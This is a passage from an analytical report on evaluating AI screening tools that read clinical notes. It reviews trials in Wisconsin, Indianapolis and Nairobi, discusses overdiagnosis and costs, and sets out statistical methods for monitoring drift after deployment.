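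Defenders of these tools argue persuasively that reviewers' mistakes are a poor reason to reject a tool, because reviewers also miss many cases without one. Stanford physicians who checked surgical lists by hand found only 55% of the eligible patients. In a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, sensitivity was 73.8% with the standard reading by two radiologists and 80.5% with AI support. Specificity was the same, and AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%.

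This is a good argument for comparing care with the tool to care without it, but it doesn't show that adding a human makes any given tool safe. A 2025 review of 52 studies, quoted in Medical Economics, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. In a trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, physicians with access to it 76%, and physicians without it 74%. A human reviewer may add little on written cases. In a clinic, the reviewer's main advantage is being able to ask the patient about something that isn't in the notes.

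Clinicians who use a tool for a long time may also get worse at assessing patients without it. Sánchez describes a study of experienced doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was not randomised and covered only three months before the introduction and three months after, so a change in patients could explain the drop. A clinic could check for a similar decline by having its staff assess a few records without the tool each month.

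### Social workers in San Francisco

*Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes an LLM-based tool at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital that searches notes and structured data for 22 kinds of social and behavioural need and matches them with services. Social workers review both the needs and the matches before any recommendation reaches a patient. The tool can also help fill in about 20 referral forms.

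*When the Domain Expert Has No Time* (Kothari, Vossler and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from the same hospital, which may or may not be the software now in use. The hospital's 23 inpatient social workers were spending more than 300 hours a week, or about 13 hours each, reading charts before they met patients. The prototype sorted its findings into 15 items, such as housing, food and substance use, and showed quotations from the notes. It marked an item green if the team had validated it and orange if the social worker had to check it. This directs social workers' limited time to the items that need checking, though a green mark may also encourage them to stop looking.

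The social workers had no time to validate the prototype, so four data scientists and clinical colleagues annotated 85 notes instead. The LLM's answers matched theirs 89% of the time, as often as the annotators' answers matched each other. On why a social work consultation took place, the match was only 65%, although a second LLM's answers had matched the first's in 92% of cases. A clinic that relied on the second LLM to check the first would have missed the disagreement with the human annotators.

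The 89% figure is also a weaker measure of missed needs than it seems. The team chose the notes so that each item would appear at least five times on average. If a need appears in 5 of 85 notes, a tool that never finds it still agrees with the annotators on 94% of the notes. The reported agreement for food insecurity was 95%, about one percentage point higher.

Recognising violence at home from a note required professional judgement that the annotators did not have, so the team replaced it with a broader item, "safety concerns", and left the social worker to judge whether the concern was violence at home.

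A tool like this saves social workers time because they read less of the chart, but it also leaves them with less information about the patient from other sources. Talking with the patient can make up for this if they ask about every kind of need, not only the ones the tool shows. The hospital is still developing a way to check whether referrals lead to help. Until it works, a social worker who approves a referral may never learn whether the patient got the meals or the bed.

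## Whether screening changes diagnoses and outcomes

A screening tool may not help patients even if clinicians respond to every flag. Researchers can find out by comparing similar patients with and without the tool, but they have rarely done this for tools that read notes. The most useful evidence comes from studies of an opioid screener in Wisconsin that reads notes, a dementia algorithm in Indianapolis that scores data already in the record, and an LLM in Nairobi that checks clinicians' notes during a visit but does not screen.

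### How an accurate tool can help nobody

A correct flag adds nothing when the problem is already recorded in the note. Afshar and colleagues illustrate their opioid screener with an emergency department note about a man with abdominal pain. The screener gave him a 68% probability of opioid misuse, but the note already listed a heroin overdose among his past illnesses.

Flagging patients also has no effect if they don't attend the follow-up visit. eRADAR is a model that uses structured data to identify patients who may have undiagnosed dementia. *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care* (Barnes, Karliner and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of it in patients over 65 whose risk scores were in the top 15%. One health system in Washington State invited 1,709 of these patients to a "brain health" visit, and only 506 (30%) completed it (Karliner, Dublin and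 colleagues, 2024, *Characteristics Associated With Primary Care–Based Dementia Screening Visit Completion*).

Even a new and correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to something useful, such as treatment, support at home, or a decision the patient wants to make while she still can.

These losses compound. In the hypothetical clinic with 10,000 patients, the tool correctly flags 425 people. If doctors would have found 40% of them anyway, the tool adds 255. If 30% of those attend, the clinic makes about 77 extra diagnoses, and if one in ten of the people diagnosed gains something important from an earlier diagnosis, about eight benefit. Of the 950 people with false flags, 285 also attend. Doubling attendance would double the number who benefit, but a more sensitive model would hardly change it.

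Screening has led to more diagnoses for some conditions. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, an October 2026 review, pools three randomised trials of software that reads heart tracings and flags patients whose heart may be pumping weakly. New diagnoses were 36% more common with the software. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reports that in the largest trial they rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients. It probably helps that an ultrasound scan can confirm the diagnosis and that effective drugs exist. Early dementia is harder to confirm, and the drugs for it are less effective.

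### Ways to compare care with and without the tool

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | One clinic before and after launch | Anything else that changed looks like an effect of the tool |
| Before and after, with comparison clinics | The change at a clinic with the tool and at similar clinics without it | The clinics might have drifted apart anyway |
| Randomised clinics | Clinics with and without the tool, chosen by lot | A few clinics can differ by chance |
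| Staggered start | Clinics before and after start dates drawn by lot | Changes over time have to be removed statistically |
| Randomised clinicians | Patients of clinicians with and without the tool | Colleagues share what they learn |
| Randomised patients | Patients whose result the clinician sees and patients whose result stays hidden | Clinicians may apply what they learn from visible results to everyone |

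Record systems can randomise patients automatically. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at Vanderbilt that runs silently and randomises patients with a positive antibody test. The study will examine whether a risk model shortens the time to diagnosis of autoimmune disease.

A randomised trial gives a fair comparison only if researchers compare everyone they randomised. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* summarises an English trial in which a model identified patients at high risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and clinics offered a test to those in the screening group. Among all high-risk patients, 5.6% of the screening group and 4.9% of the control group were diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or a related disorder, a difference that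 could easily be due to chance. The figure was 9.4% among those who took the test, but comparing it with the control group's 4.9% is unfair because people who accept a test may differ from those who don't, and the control group includes both.

The size of trial needed also depends on which patients are randomised. Suppose that in the invented clinic, 12% of flagged patients receive a diagnosis within a year if their flags stay hidden and 25% do if clinicians see them. A trial of flagged patients would need about 140 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the clinic randomised all its patients, it would need about 1,400 in each group, because showing flags to clinicians would not help patients who have none.

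Outcomes that matter more to patients, such as hospital admissions, usually require much larger trials. To detect a fall in admissions from 20% to 18% among flagged patients, the trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group. At 1,375 flags a year, the clinic would need almost nine years to recruit both groups, so it would have to join a trial with other clinics.

Hiding flags from clinicians would be wrong if the tool had proven benefit, but it can be justified until then. Patients whose flags are hidden still receive ordinary care, and a clinic that cannot assess everyone has to leave some flagged patients waiting anyway. Drawing lots among patients of similar risk is at least as fair as a waiting list. The plan should still let clinicians see dangerous results, such as a very high risk of suicide.

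### The opioid screener in Wisconsin

*Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) compared stays at the University of Wisconsin's hospital from March to October 2023, when its note-based opioid screener was in use, with stays in the same months of 2021 and 2022. The study covered 51,760 stays, about a third of them with the screener in use. Its main outcome was the share of stays in which the addiction service was consulted.

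| | 2021 and 2022 | 2023, with screener | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with an addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% | 1.09 (0.93–1.28) |
| Patients given medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.87 (0.69–1.09) |
| Consulted patients back in hospital within 30 days | 13.7% (63 of 460) | 7.9% (21 of 267) | 0.53 (0.30–0.91) |
| All patients back in hospital within 30 days | 13.9% | 14.0% | 1.00 (0.94–1.07) |

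An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The table includes 727 consultations, the total reported in UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, an account of the published study. The 2024 preprint gives 385 in its text but 727 in its own table. Only 727 fits the percentages.

The researchers designed the study to show that consultations were not much less common with the screener than before, and it did. This was a weak test, because it allowed for a fall of half a percentage point and because clinicians continued to order consultations on their own. The rate could have dropped from 1.35% to about 0.85%, more than a third, and still have been within the limit. A study that adds an alert to ordinary care should test whether care improves, and this one found no clear improvement in consultations or medication.

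The study never tested the AI without clinicians, so it cannot support the university's claim that the AI method is just as effective as relying on clinicians alone. Clinicians ordered only 34 of the 267 consultations in 2023 through the alert.

The preprint reports 4,328 alerts for the 157 flagged stays, or 127 for each consultation ordered through an alert. In a survey before the full launch, all six clinicians who responded said that the alert was helpful and did not disrupt their work. Clinicians gave no reason for about 91% of their dismissals. Without those reasons, nobody can know whether most dismissals were unrelated to the accuracy of the predictions, as the preprint concludes.

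The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* finds that, of the three conditions, opioid use disorder has the strongest evidence for AI-assisted screening.

### Whether the alert reduced readmissions

Of the 267 patients in the study who had a consultation, 21 were readmitted within 30 days, compared with about 37 expected at the earlier rate. The university attributes the improvement to patients the AI had identified, but the comparison includes everyone who had a consultation.

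The 34 consultations ordered through the alert cannot account for the difference. At the earlier rate, about five of those patients would have been readmitted. Even if the alert had prevented all five readmissions, 11 of the 16 would need another explanation.

The alert may also have worked indirectly, if clinicians dismissed it but then thought about the patient and ordered the consultation the usual way later. Afshar and colleagues suggest that the repeated reminders helped, which is possible, but the other results don't fit well with better care. The median time to ordering a consultation rose from 8.4 to 11.7 hours. Among consulted patients, smaller shares received buprenorphine, methadone and naltrexone in 2023, although the falls for the first two could be due to chance.

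A different mix of patients is at least as likely to explain the fall in readmissions. Alcohol misuse was less common among consulted patients in 2023 (22.5%, down from 32.0%), as were liver disease and high blood pressure. The researchers adjusted for an overall illness score, age, sex, ethnicity and insurance, but this may not fully account for such differences. Once alerts began, they may also have changed whom clinicians referred, making the two consulted groups different. Counting only the people who took the test in the English heart trial creates the same problem. With only 21 readmissions in 2023, chance could also explain part of the fall.

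Evidence on addiction services themselves makes a large effect of the alert less likely. Rostam-Abadi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Addiction Consult Services, Mortality, and Acute Care Utilization in Inpatients*, analysed a trial in which six New York hospitals started new consultation services on randomly assigned dates. In the year after discharge, patients made 21% fewer emergency visits, but hospital admissions (ratio 0.99) and deaths were practically unchanged.

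Lowenstein, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Hospital-Based Addiction Consult Service Implementation and Hospital Length-of-Stay*, compared a Philadelphia hospital that started an addiction consult service with three that did not. The share of patients who left on an effective dose of medication rose 8 percentage points more there than at the other hospitals, but 30-day readmissions did not detectably change. If starting a whole service did not detectably change readmissions, an alert that recommends an existing service is unlikely to have almost halved them.

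The odds ratio of 1.00 among all patients does not settle whether the screener reduced readmissions. In 2023, 1,664 patients returned to the hospital, so preventing 16 readmissions would have changed the total by about 1%, far too little for the study to detect. It would be more useful to study everyone the screener flagged, whether or not they had a consultation, a group that falls between the two the researchers analysed. They could have run the screener on the notes from 2021 and 2022 and compared the patients it flagged with those it flagged in 2023. Both groups would then have been chosen in the same way, although other changes over time could still have affected the comparison.

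### The dementia trial in Indianapolis

*Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care* (Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 5,325 patients aged 65 or over at nine clinics in low-income neighbourhoods of Indianapolis. None of the patients had a recorded diagnosis of dementia or mild cognitive impairment. The researchers randomly assigned the clinics to three groups of three. The first group gave usual care, and the second used an algorithm that estimated each patient's risk from their record. The third used the algorithm and also invited patients to answer ten online questions about memory and daily life, which takes less than three minutes.

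If either result was positive, the doctor received a message explaining the main reasons and recommending referral to a memory centre. The main outcome was a new diagnosis code for dementia or mild cognitive impairment within 12 months.

| | Usual care | Algorithm alone | Algorithm and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in each clinic | 547, 583, 594 | 27, 461, 812 | 470, 700, 1,131 |
| New diagnosis | 12.4% (213 of 1,724) | 10.3% (134 of 1,300) | 15.4% (355 of 2,301) |
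| Tests or drugs used for dementia | 29.0% | 27.8% | 36.7% |
| Adjusted odds ratio for a diagnosis | | 0.84 (0.63–1.11) | 1.31 (1.05–1.64) |

Sending the algorithm's results to doctors did not by itself increase diagnoses, even though the algorithm had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% in earlier research.

With the questionnaire, the rate of diagnosis rose by 3 percentage points, or about 71 extra patients. This is a 25% relative increase in the rate and a 31% increase in the odds, though the paper sometimes gives 31% as the increase in the rate.

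Only 476 of the 2,301 patients (21%) completed the questionnaire. The paper reports 290 diagnoses among the 1,825 who did not complete it (15.9%), which leaves 65 among the 476 who did (13.7%). At the usual-care rate, there would have been about 226 diagnoses in the first group and 59 in the second, so around nine-tenths of the extra diagnoses were in patients who never completed the questionnaire.

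People who can complete an online form probably have better memories than those who can't, so the questionnaire may have helped its users more than these figures suggest. But it can't directly explain the extra diagnoses among patients who didn't complete it. Boustani and colleagues suggest that having the questionnaire made doctors trust the algorithm more, though the trial did not measure trust. If they are right, the finding is important, because whether the same model works would depend on what accompanies it. A simpler explanation is that the clinics differed from the start.

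### What nine clinics and coded diagnoses can show

Randomising nine clinics may leave the groups less alike than randomising thousands of patients individually would. Nearly half the patients in the questionnaire group attended a single clinic. If that clinic's diagnosis rate was 6 percentage points higher because its doctors recorded memory problems more readily than others, the group's rate would be about 3 points higher, enough to account for the whole effect.

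The researchers allowed for clustering and estimated that differences between clinics accounted for less than 1% of the variation in diagnoses. With an average of 592 patients per clinic, even 1% would reduce each clinic's information to that of about 86 independent patients. The true figure may be much smaller than 1%, but nine clinics are too few to estimate it well. The published interval for the unadjusted odds ratio, 1.04 to 1.61, is only a little wider than the 1.08 to 1.55 that would result from treating patients as individually randomised.

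Diagnoses were 2 points lower with the algorithm alone than with usual care. The algorithm is very unlikely to have prevented diagnoses, so this difference probably came from chance or from the clinics. The 3-point rise with the questionnaire is not much bigger, so it could also have arisen without a real effect. Comparing each clinic's rate with its own rate in the year before the trial would help test this, as would repeating the trial elsewhere. *Digital Detection of Dementia (D Cubed) Trials* (Boustani and Fowler, 2024) describes a parallel trial in south Florida that could provide such a check.

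The diagnoses came from billing codes, which are an imperfect record of who has dementia. In the North Carolina study by Kistler and colleagues, a quarter of the patients identified by codes and prescriptions had no impairment according to their charts. An extra code in Indianapolis could therefore mean a newly discovered illness, a known illness that a doctor finally coded, or a mistake. The usual-care rate of 12.4% in one year was about twice what the researchers had expected, which suggests coding habits had a large influence. An assessor who did not know each patient's group could have examined a sample of the new cases.

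More diagnoses also took more work. About 177 more patients than expected had tests or started drugs, or 2.5 for each extra diagnosis, and someone had to order the tests, explain them and act on the results. According to the paper, the combined approach required no extra time or effort from the clinical team, which may be true of the screening step but not of this follow-up work. Some of the tests were common blood tests that doctors may have ordered for other reasons, but randomisation makes this less likely to explain the difference between groups.

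The trial did not measure whether patients or their families were better off. Boustani and colleagues acknowledge that the US Preventive Services Task Force has found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against screening for cognitive impairment.

### An LLM that checks notes in Nairobi

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, July 2026) reports the largest of these trials to use an LLM. The trial tested advice to clinicians during visits, not screening, and its patients were already ill and had come for help. Penda Health, which runs the 16 clinics in the trial, uses a tool called AI Consult that sends each visit's notes and coded data to GPT-4o as the clinician enters them. The clinician then sees a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. Most visits were with clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and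 often work without a doctor nearby.

The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by a panel of doctors. It included returning with the same problem, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

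Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The direction can change like this because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. The adjusted figure is the better one, but it is not strong evidence of benefit because the raw figures slightly favour usual care.

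The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures, so it does not rule out a smaller effect. The tool's estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients.

When doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with the tool for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But clinical officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may be in the writing and not in the care. The same problem can arise in any study that judges a note-based tool by the quality of notes.

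Two of the secondary results are closer to screening, and neither shows an improvement. With the tool, clinical officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults and tested 5.1% of people at risk of diabetes. Without it, the figures were 5.5% and 5.8%. Advice during a visit may be a poor way to find conditions unrelated to the patient's reason for coming, especially if the clinician already has a feverish child to treat.

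Clinical officers also often did not fully follow good advice. The doctors reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated about 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and ignored it in 232. The doctors considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice justified in 284 of the 1,000 cases.

WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician who credits the tool with a diagnosis in a child she would otherwise have sent home. The story may be accurate, and such cases matter, but it can't show how often the tool distracts clinicians from something else, so evaluating the tool also requires the average result.

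### Overdiagnosis and the harm of false flags

Overdiagnosis is the correct diagnosis of a condition that would never have troubled the patient. It differs from a false positive because the patient meets the definition of the disease. For example, the tool might flag an 84-year-old man with severe heart failure, and a specialist might correctly diagnose mild cognitive impairment. If he dies of his heart disease two years later with his memory hardly changed, the diagnosis may have brought him only worry, tests and a dispute over whether he should drive.

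Accuracy studies cannot detect unnecessary diagnoses because they count the flags that led to them as successes. Trials that count only diagnoses cannot detect them either. In Indianapolis, some of the extra patients diagnosed may have received timely help, and others may not have needed a diagnosis. A longer trial could partly distinguish these groups. If the tool only brings diagnoses forward, the usual-care group should catch up after a few years. If a gap remains, some of the extra diagnoses were probably unnecessary. Researchers should also count advanced cases and crises, which should become less common if earlier diagnosis helps.

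Studies that measure time from diagnosis have a related problem. For example, a woman might need a nursing home at 82 whatever anyone does. If her doctor diagnoses dementia at 79, she lives at home for three years after the diagnosis. If a tool leads to the diagnosis at 76, she lives at home for six years after it, even though she still moves at 82. This is called lead-time bias, and researchers can avoid it by counting time from randomisation instead.

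A false flag can cause worry and a needless appointment, and it can also change how staff treat a patient. In Wisconsin, everyone who opened the chart saw an alert that the patient was at high risk of opioid misuse. If that was wrong, a doctor might have given too little pain relief after an operation, or trusted the patient less. The study does not report how many of the 157 flagged stays involved patients without the disorder, or how staff treated those patients. Researchers running a trial of such a tool should follow up the flagged patients who turn out not to have the condition, and ask them about worry, pain control and how staff treated them.

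### What screening costs

Afshar and colleagues report unusually detailed costs for the Wisconsin screener. Building it, connecting it to the record and training staff cost $355,700 over 28 months. Running it for eight months cost another $106,100, of which $101,400 paid for technical staff. Extra clinical time, counselling and medication cost $1,900, which also suggests that treatment changed little.

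The researchers divided the running costs by the 15.6 readmissions they believe the screener prevented, which gave $6,801 per readmission. An average readmission costs about $16,300, so the screener appears to save money. The university's account reports savings of $108,800, but that is 16 times $6,801, so it is roughly what the hospital spent to run the screener.

| | If the screener prevented 15.6 readmissions | If it prevented 5 |
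|---|---|---|
| Running cost per readmission prevented | $6,801 | About $21,000 |
| Value of the readmissions prevented | About $254,000 | About $82,000 |
| Result for eight months, without start-up costs | About $148,000 saved | About $25,000 lost |

The left column assumes that the screener caused the entire fall in readmissions, in which case the savings would repay the start-up costs in about 19 months. The right column assumes that it prevented every readmission expected among the 34 patients referred through the alert, and even that is generous. The screener may still be worth paying for if it gets people treatment that keeps them alive, but the study did not find an increase in treatment.

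In Nairobi, the LLM cost about four cents per patient, excluding software development and support, which were the main expenses in Wisconsin. At that price, running an LLM on the notes of all 10,000 patients in the hypothetical clinic would cost about $400, less than the cost of a day's work by the staff who assess the patients it flags. Spending on antibiotics in Nairobi was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, according to an analysis that the researchers added after the trial.

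## Monitoring, updating and withdrawing the tool

A tool that helps patients at launch may stop helping them as the clinic's notes, patients and software change. The model will still return a score for each patient, even if the score is no longer right. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US regulator, came with a plan for surveillance after launch.

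### Three kinds of change

Drift is a change over time that can alter a tool's performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. First, the inputs can change while a given note still indicates the same chance of illness, as when younger patients join the clinic. Second, the condition can become more or less common, as in an outbreak, while the people who have it present the same way as before. Third, the chance of illness indicated by a given note can change, which can happen suddenly when diagnostic criteria change.

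The clinic with 10,000 patients can partly tell these changes apart by looking at both the flagged share and the PPV. At launch, the tool flags 13.75% of patients, and 31% of the flags are correct. If the flagged share rises to 17.5% because prevalence has doubled to 10%, the PPV rises to 49%. If it rises to 17.5% because a new note template is triggering false flags, the PPV falls to 24%. If stricter criteria mean that only 300 of the 425 correctly flagged patients still count as ill, the PPV falls to 22% but the flagged share stays at 13.75%, so a clinic that only counted flags would miss the change. Several changes often occur together, and then somebody has to read the notes to find out what happened.

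### Changes that start in the notes

| Cause | What changes | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| New template | Every note now contains a phrase such as "Memory: no concerns" | Compare flags in the weeks before and after the template's start date |
| AI-written notes | Notes become longer, repeat earlier findings and may mention diagnoses nobody has confirmed | Record which notes a program drafted, and compare flags with and without them |
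| A new clinic joins | Different patients, abbreviations and habits of writing | Report its results separately, after a silent test there |
| The supplier changes the LLM | The same note gets a different answer | Run a fixed set of test notes every day |

AI-written notes are the newest of these causes. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when one LLM reads what another has written. They took the records of 300 hospital admissions from before LLMs existed, inserted summaries written by an LLM, and had seven models describe each hospital stay. Another LLM rated the accuracy of the descriptions from 1 to 5. When inserted summaries made up half the record, the main model scored 0.47 points lower than with the same amount of copied human text. Copied notes that an LLM had reworded did not cause this drop, so it came from the content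 of the summaries and not their style. The effect was modest, about half as large as the ordinary variation between two runs.

In a second experiment, the researchers added a possible diagnosis that nothing in the record supported. The main model repeated it in 25% of cases when it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16% when it was not. It nearly always still described the diagnosis as a possibility. The usual quality scores did not detect the error. A clinician who checked 24 of the cases thought only 14 contained a realistic example of this mistake, but the model had repeated the diagnosis in half of those.

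Such errors may well affect screening more than the summaries Liu and colleagues studied. If one positive note is enough for a flag, as in the Mass General Brigham workflow, a single unsupported "possible early dementia" will flag the patient. If a doctor writes "screening tool suggests memory problem" in a note, the tool may also count its own earlier result as new evidence the next time it runs, so the software should skip text about its own results.

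A change of LLM version is harder to see because it happens on the supplier's side. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that such a change can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change in the product's own code. In the small manual tests in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), some versions of Anthropic's Claude added explanations to answers that were supposed to contain only code, or wrapped them in extra data. Either would break a screening tool that accepts only a bare "yes" or "no". One function from the same version passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have made an unannounced change, but LLM answers also vary from run to run, and one failure is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

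Guan and colleagues report an older result in which GPT-4 changed its answer to 25.5% of radiology examination questions when researchers repeated them months later. The same doubt applies here, because some of those answers may also have changed between two runs on the same day. A clinic should measure this same-day variation before interpreting a difference between months.

The clinic has to rerun the whole test for each new version, because it probably can't reliably pick out the notes most likely to be affected. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that, on programming problems, a signal based on changes in the model's probabilities worked fairly well for one update and much less well for the next.

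### What to track, and how often

| | What to track | Who looks |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Eligible patients without a score, failed uploads, time from note to score, version numbers, answers to the fixed test notes, new and unopened flags | Software lead |
| Monthly | Flagged share and spread of scores at each site, length and number of notes, share of notes drafted by AI, PPV among assessed patients, reasons for declining flags, results of the audit of unflagged patients | Screening nurse and clinical lead |
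| Yearly | Sensitivity from the year's pooled audits, calibration, accuracy in each patient group, the threshold, and whether the tool still finds enough extra cases to justify its cost | The group that set the threshold |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds signals that take almost no effort to collect, such as IT support requests and clusters of overridden results. It recommends regular reviews, with extra ones after an incident, a sudden shift or a software update. Without the extra reviews, the nurse could receive four weeks of false flags from a template introduced on the 2nd of the month before the next regular review.

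Testing a model on a fixed set of notes can reveal changes in the model, but not in the patients it is used on. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) makes this point about LLMs that grade the output of other clinical systems, and recommends that clinicians also review new cases, including those the grader rejected. For a screening tool, the equivalent is to review unflagged patients as well as flagged ones.

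Monitoring should also track the age of the input data. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) logged every prediction made by an intensive care model in Bern that uses structured data. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under two hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors order fewer tests for patients who worry them less. The developers had looked for this effect before launch but found only a minor one, because their test left out periods with missing measurements. A note-based tool could similarly underestimate the risk of a patient who has stopped coming to the clinic, so the monthly report should count low scores based on old or sparse notes.

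### The stability index and control charts

Accuracy takes months to measure, but the clinic knows today's scores today. A common way to compare them with earlier scores is the population stability index, which banks use to check whether loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. The clinic divides scores into bands and computes

index = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

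where e is the earlier share of patients in a band and a is the current share. The index is zero if nothing has changed. By custom, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift.

Suppose the flagged share in the invented clinic rises from 13.75% to 20%. With two bands, flagged and unflagged, the calculation is

(0.20 − 0.1375) × ln(0.20 ÷ 0.1375) + (0.80 − 0.8625) × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.8625) = 0.023 + 0.005 = 0.028

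The two-band index is still far below the usual alarm threshold, although referrals have risen by 45%. It would not reach 0.1 until the tool flagged about 26% of patients. The clinic now receives eight flagged patients a day, which is as many as it can assess, so every busy week adds to the waiting list.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, discuss the weaknesses of such rules of thumb. The customary limits ignore the number of patients and bands. With ten equal bands and only 50 patients, chance alone produces an index of nearly 0.2 on average, which would count as a moderate shift although nothing had happened. A band with no patients makes the index impossible to calculate. And the index cannot distinguish a real change in the population from a change in how somebody measures it.

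A control chart takes the number of patients into account. The clinic plots the flagged share for each batch of patients and investigates if it goes more than three standard deviations above or below its usual value. For a usual share p and a batch of n patients, the upper limit is

p + 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 200 patients, about a week's screening, the limit for the share flagged is 21%, so a week with 20% flagged raises no alarm. With 1,000 patients the limit is 17%, and 20% is well above it, but that batch takes five weeks to collect. If the true share has risen to 20%, each weekly batch has about a one in three chance of crossing its limit. The weekly chart will therefore often raise the alarm sooner, but it has about a 13% chance of missing the change for all five weeks, so it makes sense to run both charts.

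A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better for detecting smaller changes because it adds up small excesses over time. The clinic expects 27.5 flags a week. Each week it subtracts 30 from the number of flags and adds the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. The clinic investigates when the total reaches 20. If the flagged share rises to 17%, or 34 flags a week, the total grows by about four a week and reaches the limit in about five weeks. The weekly chart with limits at three standard deviations would take about four months on average to detect the same rise.

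A clinic can also set some limits without statistics. If more than eight flags a day overwhelm the staff, the manager needs to know when the count exceeds eight, even if the increase is due to chance.

### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services in Israel uses a model with 48 inputs from structured data to estimate each chronic patient's risk of hospital admission within a year, and nurses contact high-risk patients more often. Clalit trained the model on data from 2018 and monitored its inputs after launch. Noori and colleagues describe how, in mid-2023, the monitoring system detected a shift in the distribution of values for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in blood. The shift came from a new test kit that Clalit had introduced everywhere in March, not from a change in the patients.

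The shift grew slowly because the model uses each patient's most recent LDH value and many patients had not yet had another test. To estimate its effect, the team reran the model every three months up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the shift would have moved the risk score by more than 0.1 percentage points in nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 percentage point in about 1%.

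For about 90% of patients, the score would have moved by a tenth of a point or less, which would hardly ever change what a nurse does. Even a one-point change matters only near a threshold. The case is therefore better evidence for monitoring inputs than for Noori and colleagues' conclusion that small drifts could lead to clinically meaningful errors. Clalit found the problem within months, before most of the effect had built up, and without waiting a year to see who went into hospital. Finding it early would have mattered much more if the model had relied heavily on the affected input.

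For a tool that reads clinical notes, a change to the note template is the closest equivalent to a new test kit, except that a new template can affect every new note from the day it is introduced.

### Formal tests and the cost of false alarms

Most hospitals check their models occasionally and by hand, often only after somebody complains. Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should instead use formal statistical tests with known error rates, which would make decisions reproducible and limit false alarms. The hospital first tests whether the data have changed. If they have, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, then looks for the patients most affected. They also argue that average performance can hide a failure in one group until many patients have been harmed.

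The argument is sound, but the tests need many patients with a known diagnosis. Suppose the invented clinic, which assesses about 115 flagged patients a month, tolerates a fall in PPV from 31% to 26%. With the usual 5% error rate, the observed PPV would have to drop to about 19% before a test on one month's patients raised an alarm. With a full year's patients, a drop to 24% would be enough.

The absence of an alarm therefore does not show that the tool still works. Dolin and colleagues suggest that their test of a tolerated drop is particularly useful for showing that performance has held up, but the test assumes that performance is acceptable unless the data show otherwise. A tool would pass every time if the clinic had very little data. To show that the tool still works, the clinic has to start from the opposite assumption, that performance has fallen by more than the tolerated amount,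 and require data that rule this out. This stricter test is the right one for a new version, when patients lose nothing if the clinic keeps the old version a little longer. The paper also leaves out LLMs, whose outputs vary randomly, a problem that its tests do not cover.

Narrower control limits produce more false alarms. A chart with limits at three standard deviations gives a false alarm in roughly one batch out of 370, so a clinic that charts 20 measures every week can expect about three a year. With limits at two standard deviations, it would get about 47, and staff would soon stop investigating them, just as clinicians stop reading alerts that come too often.

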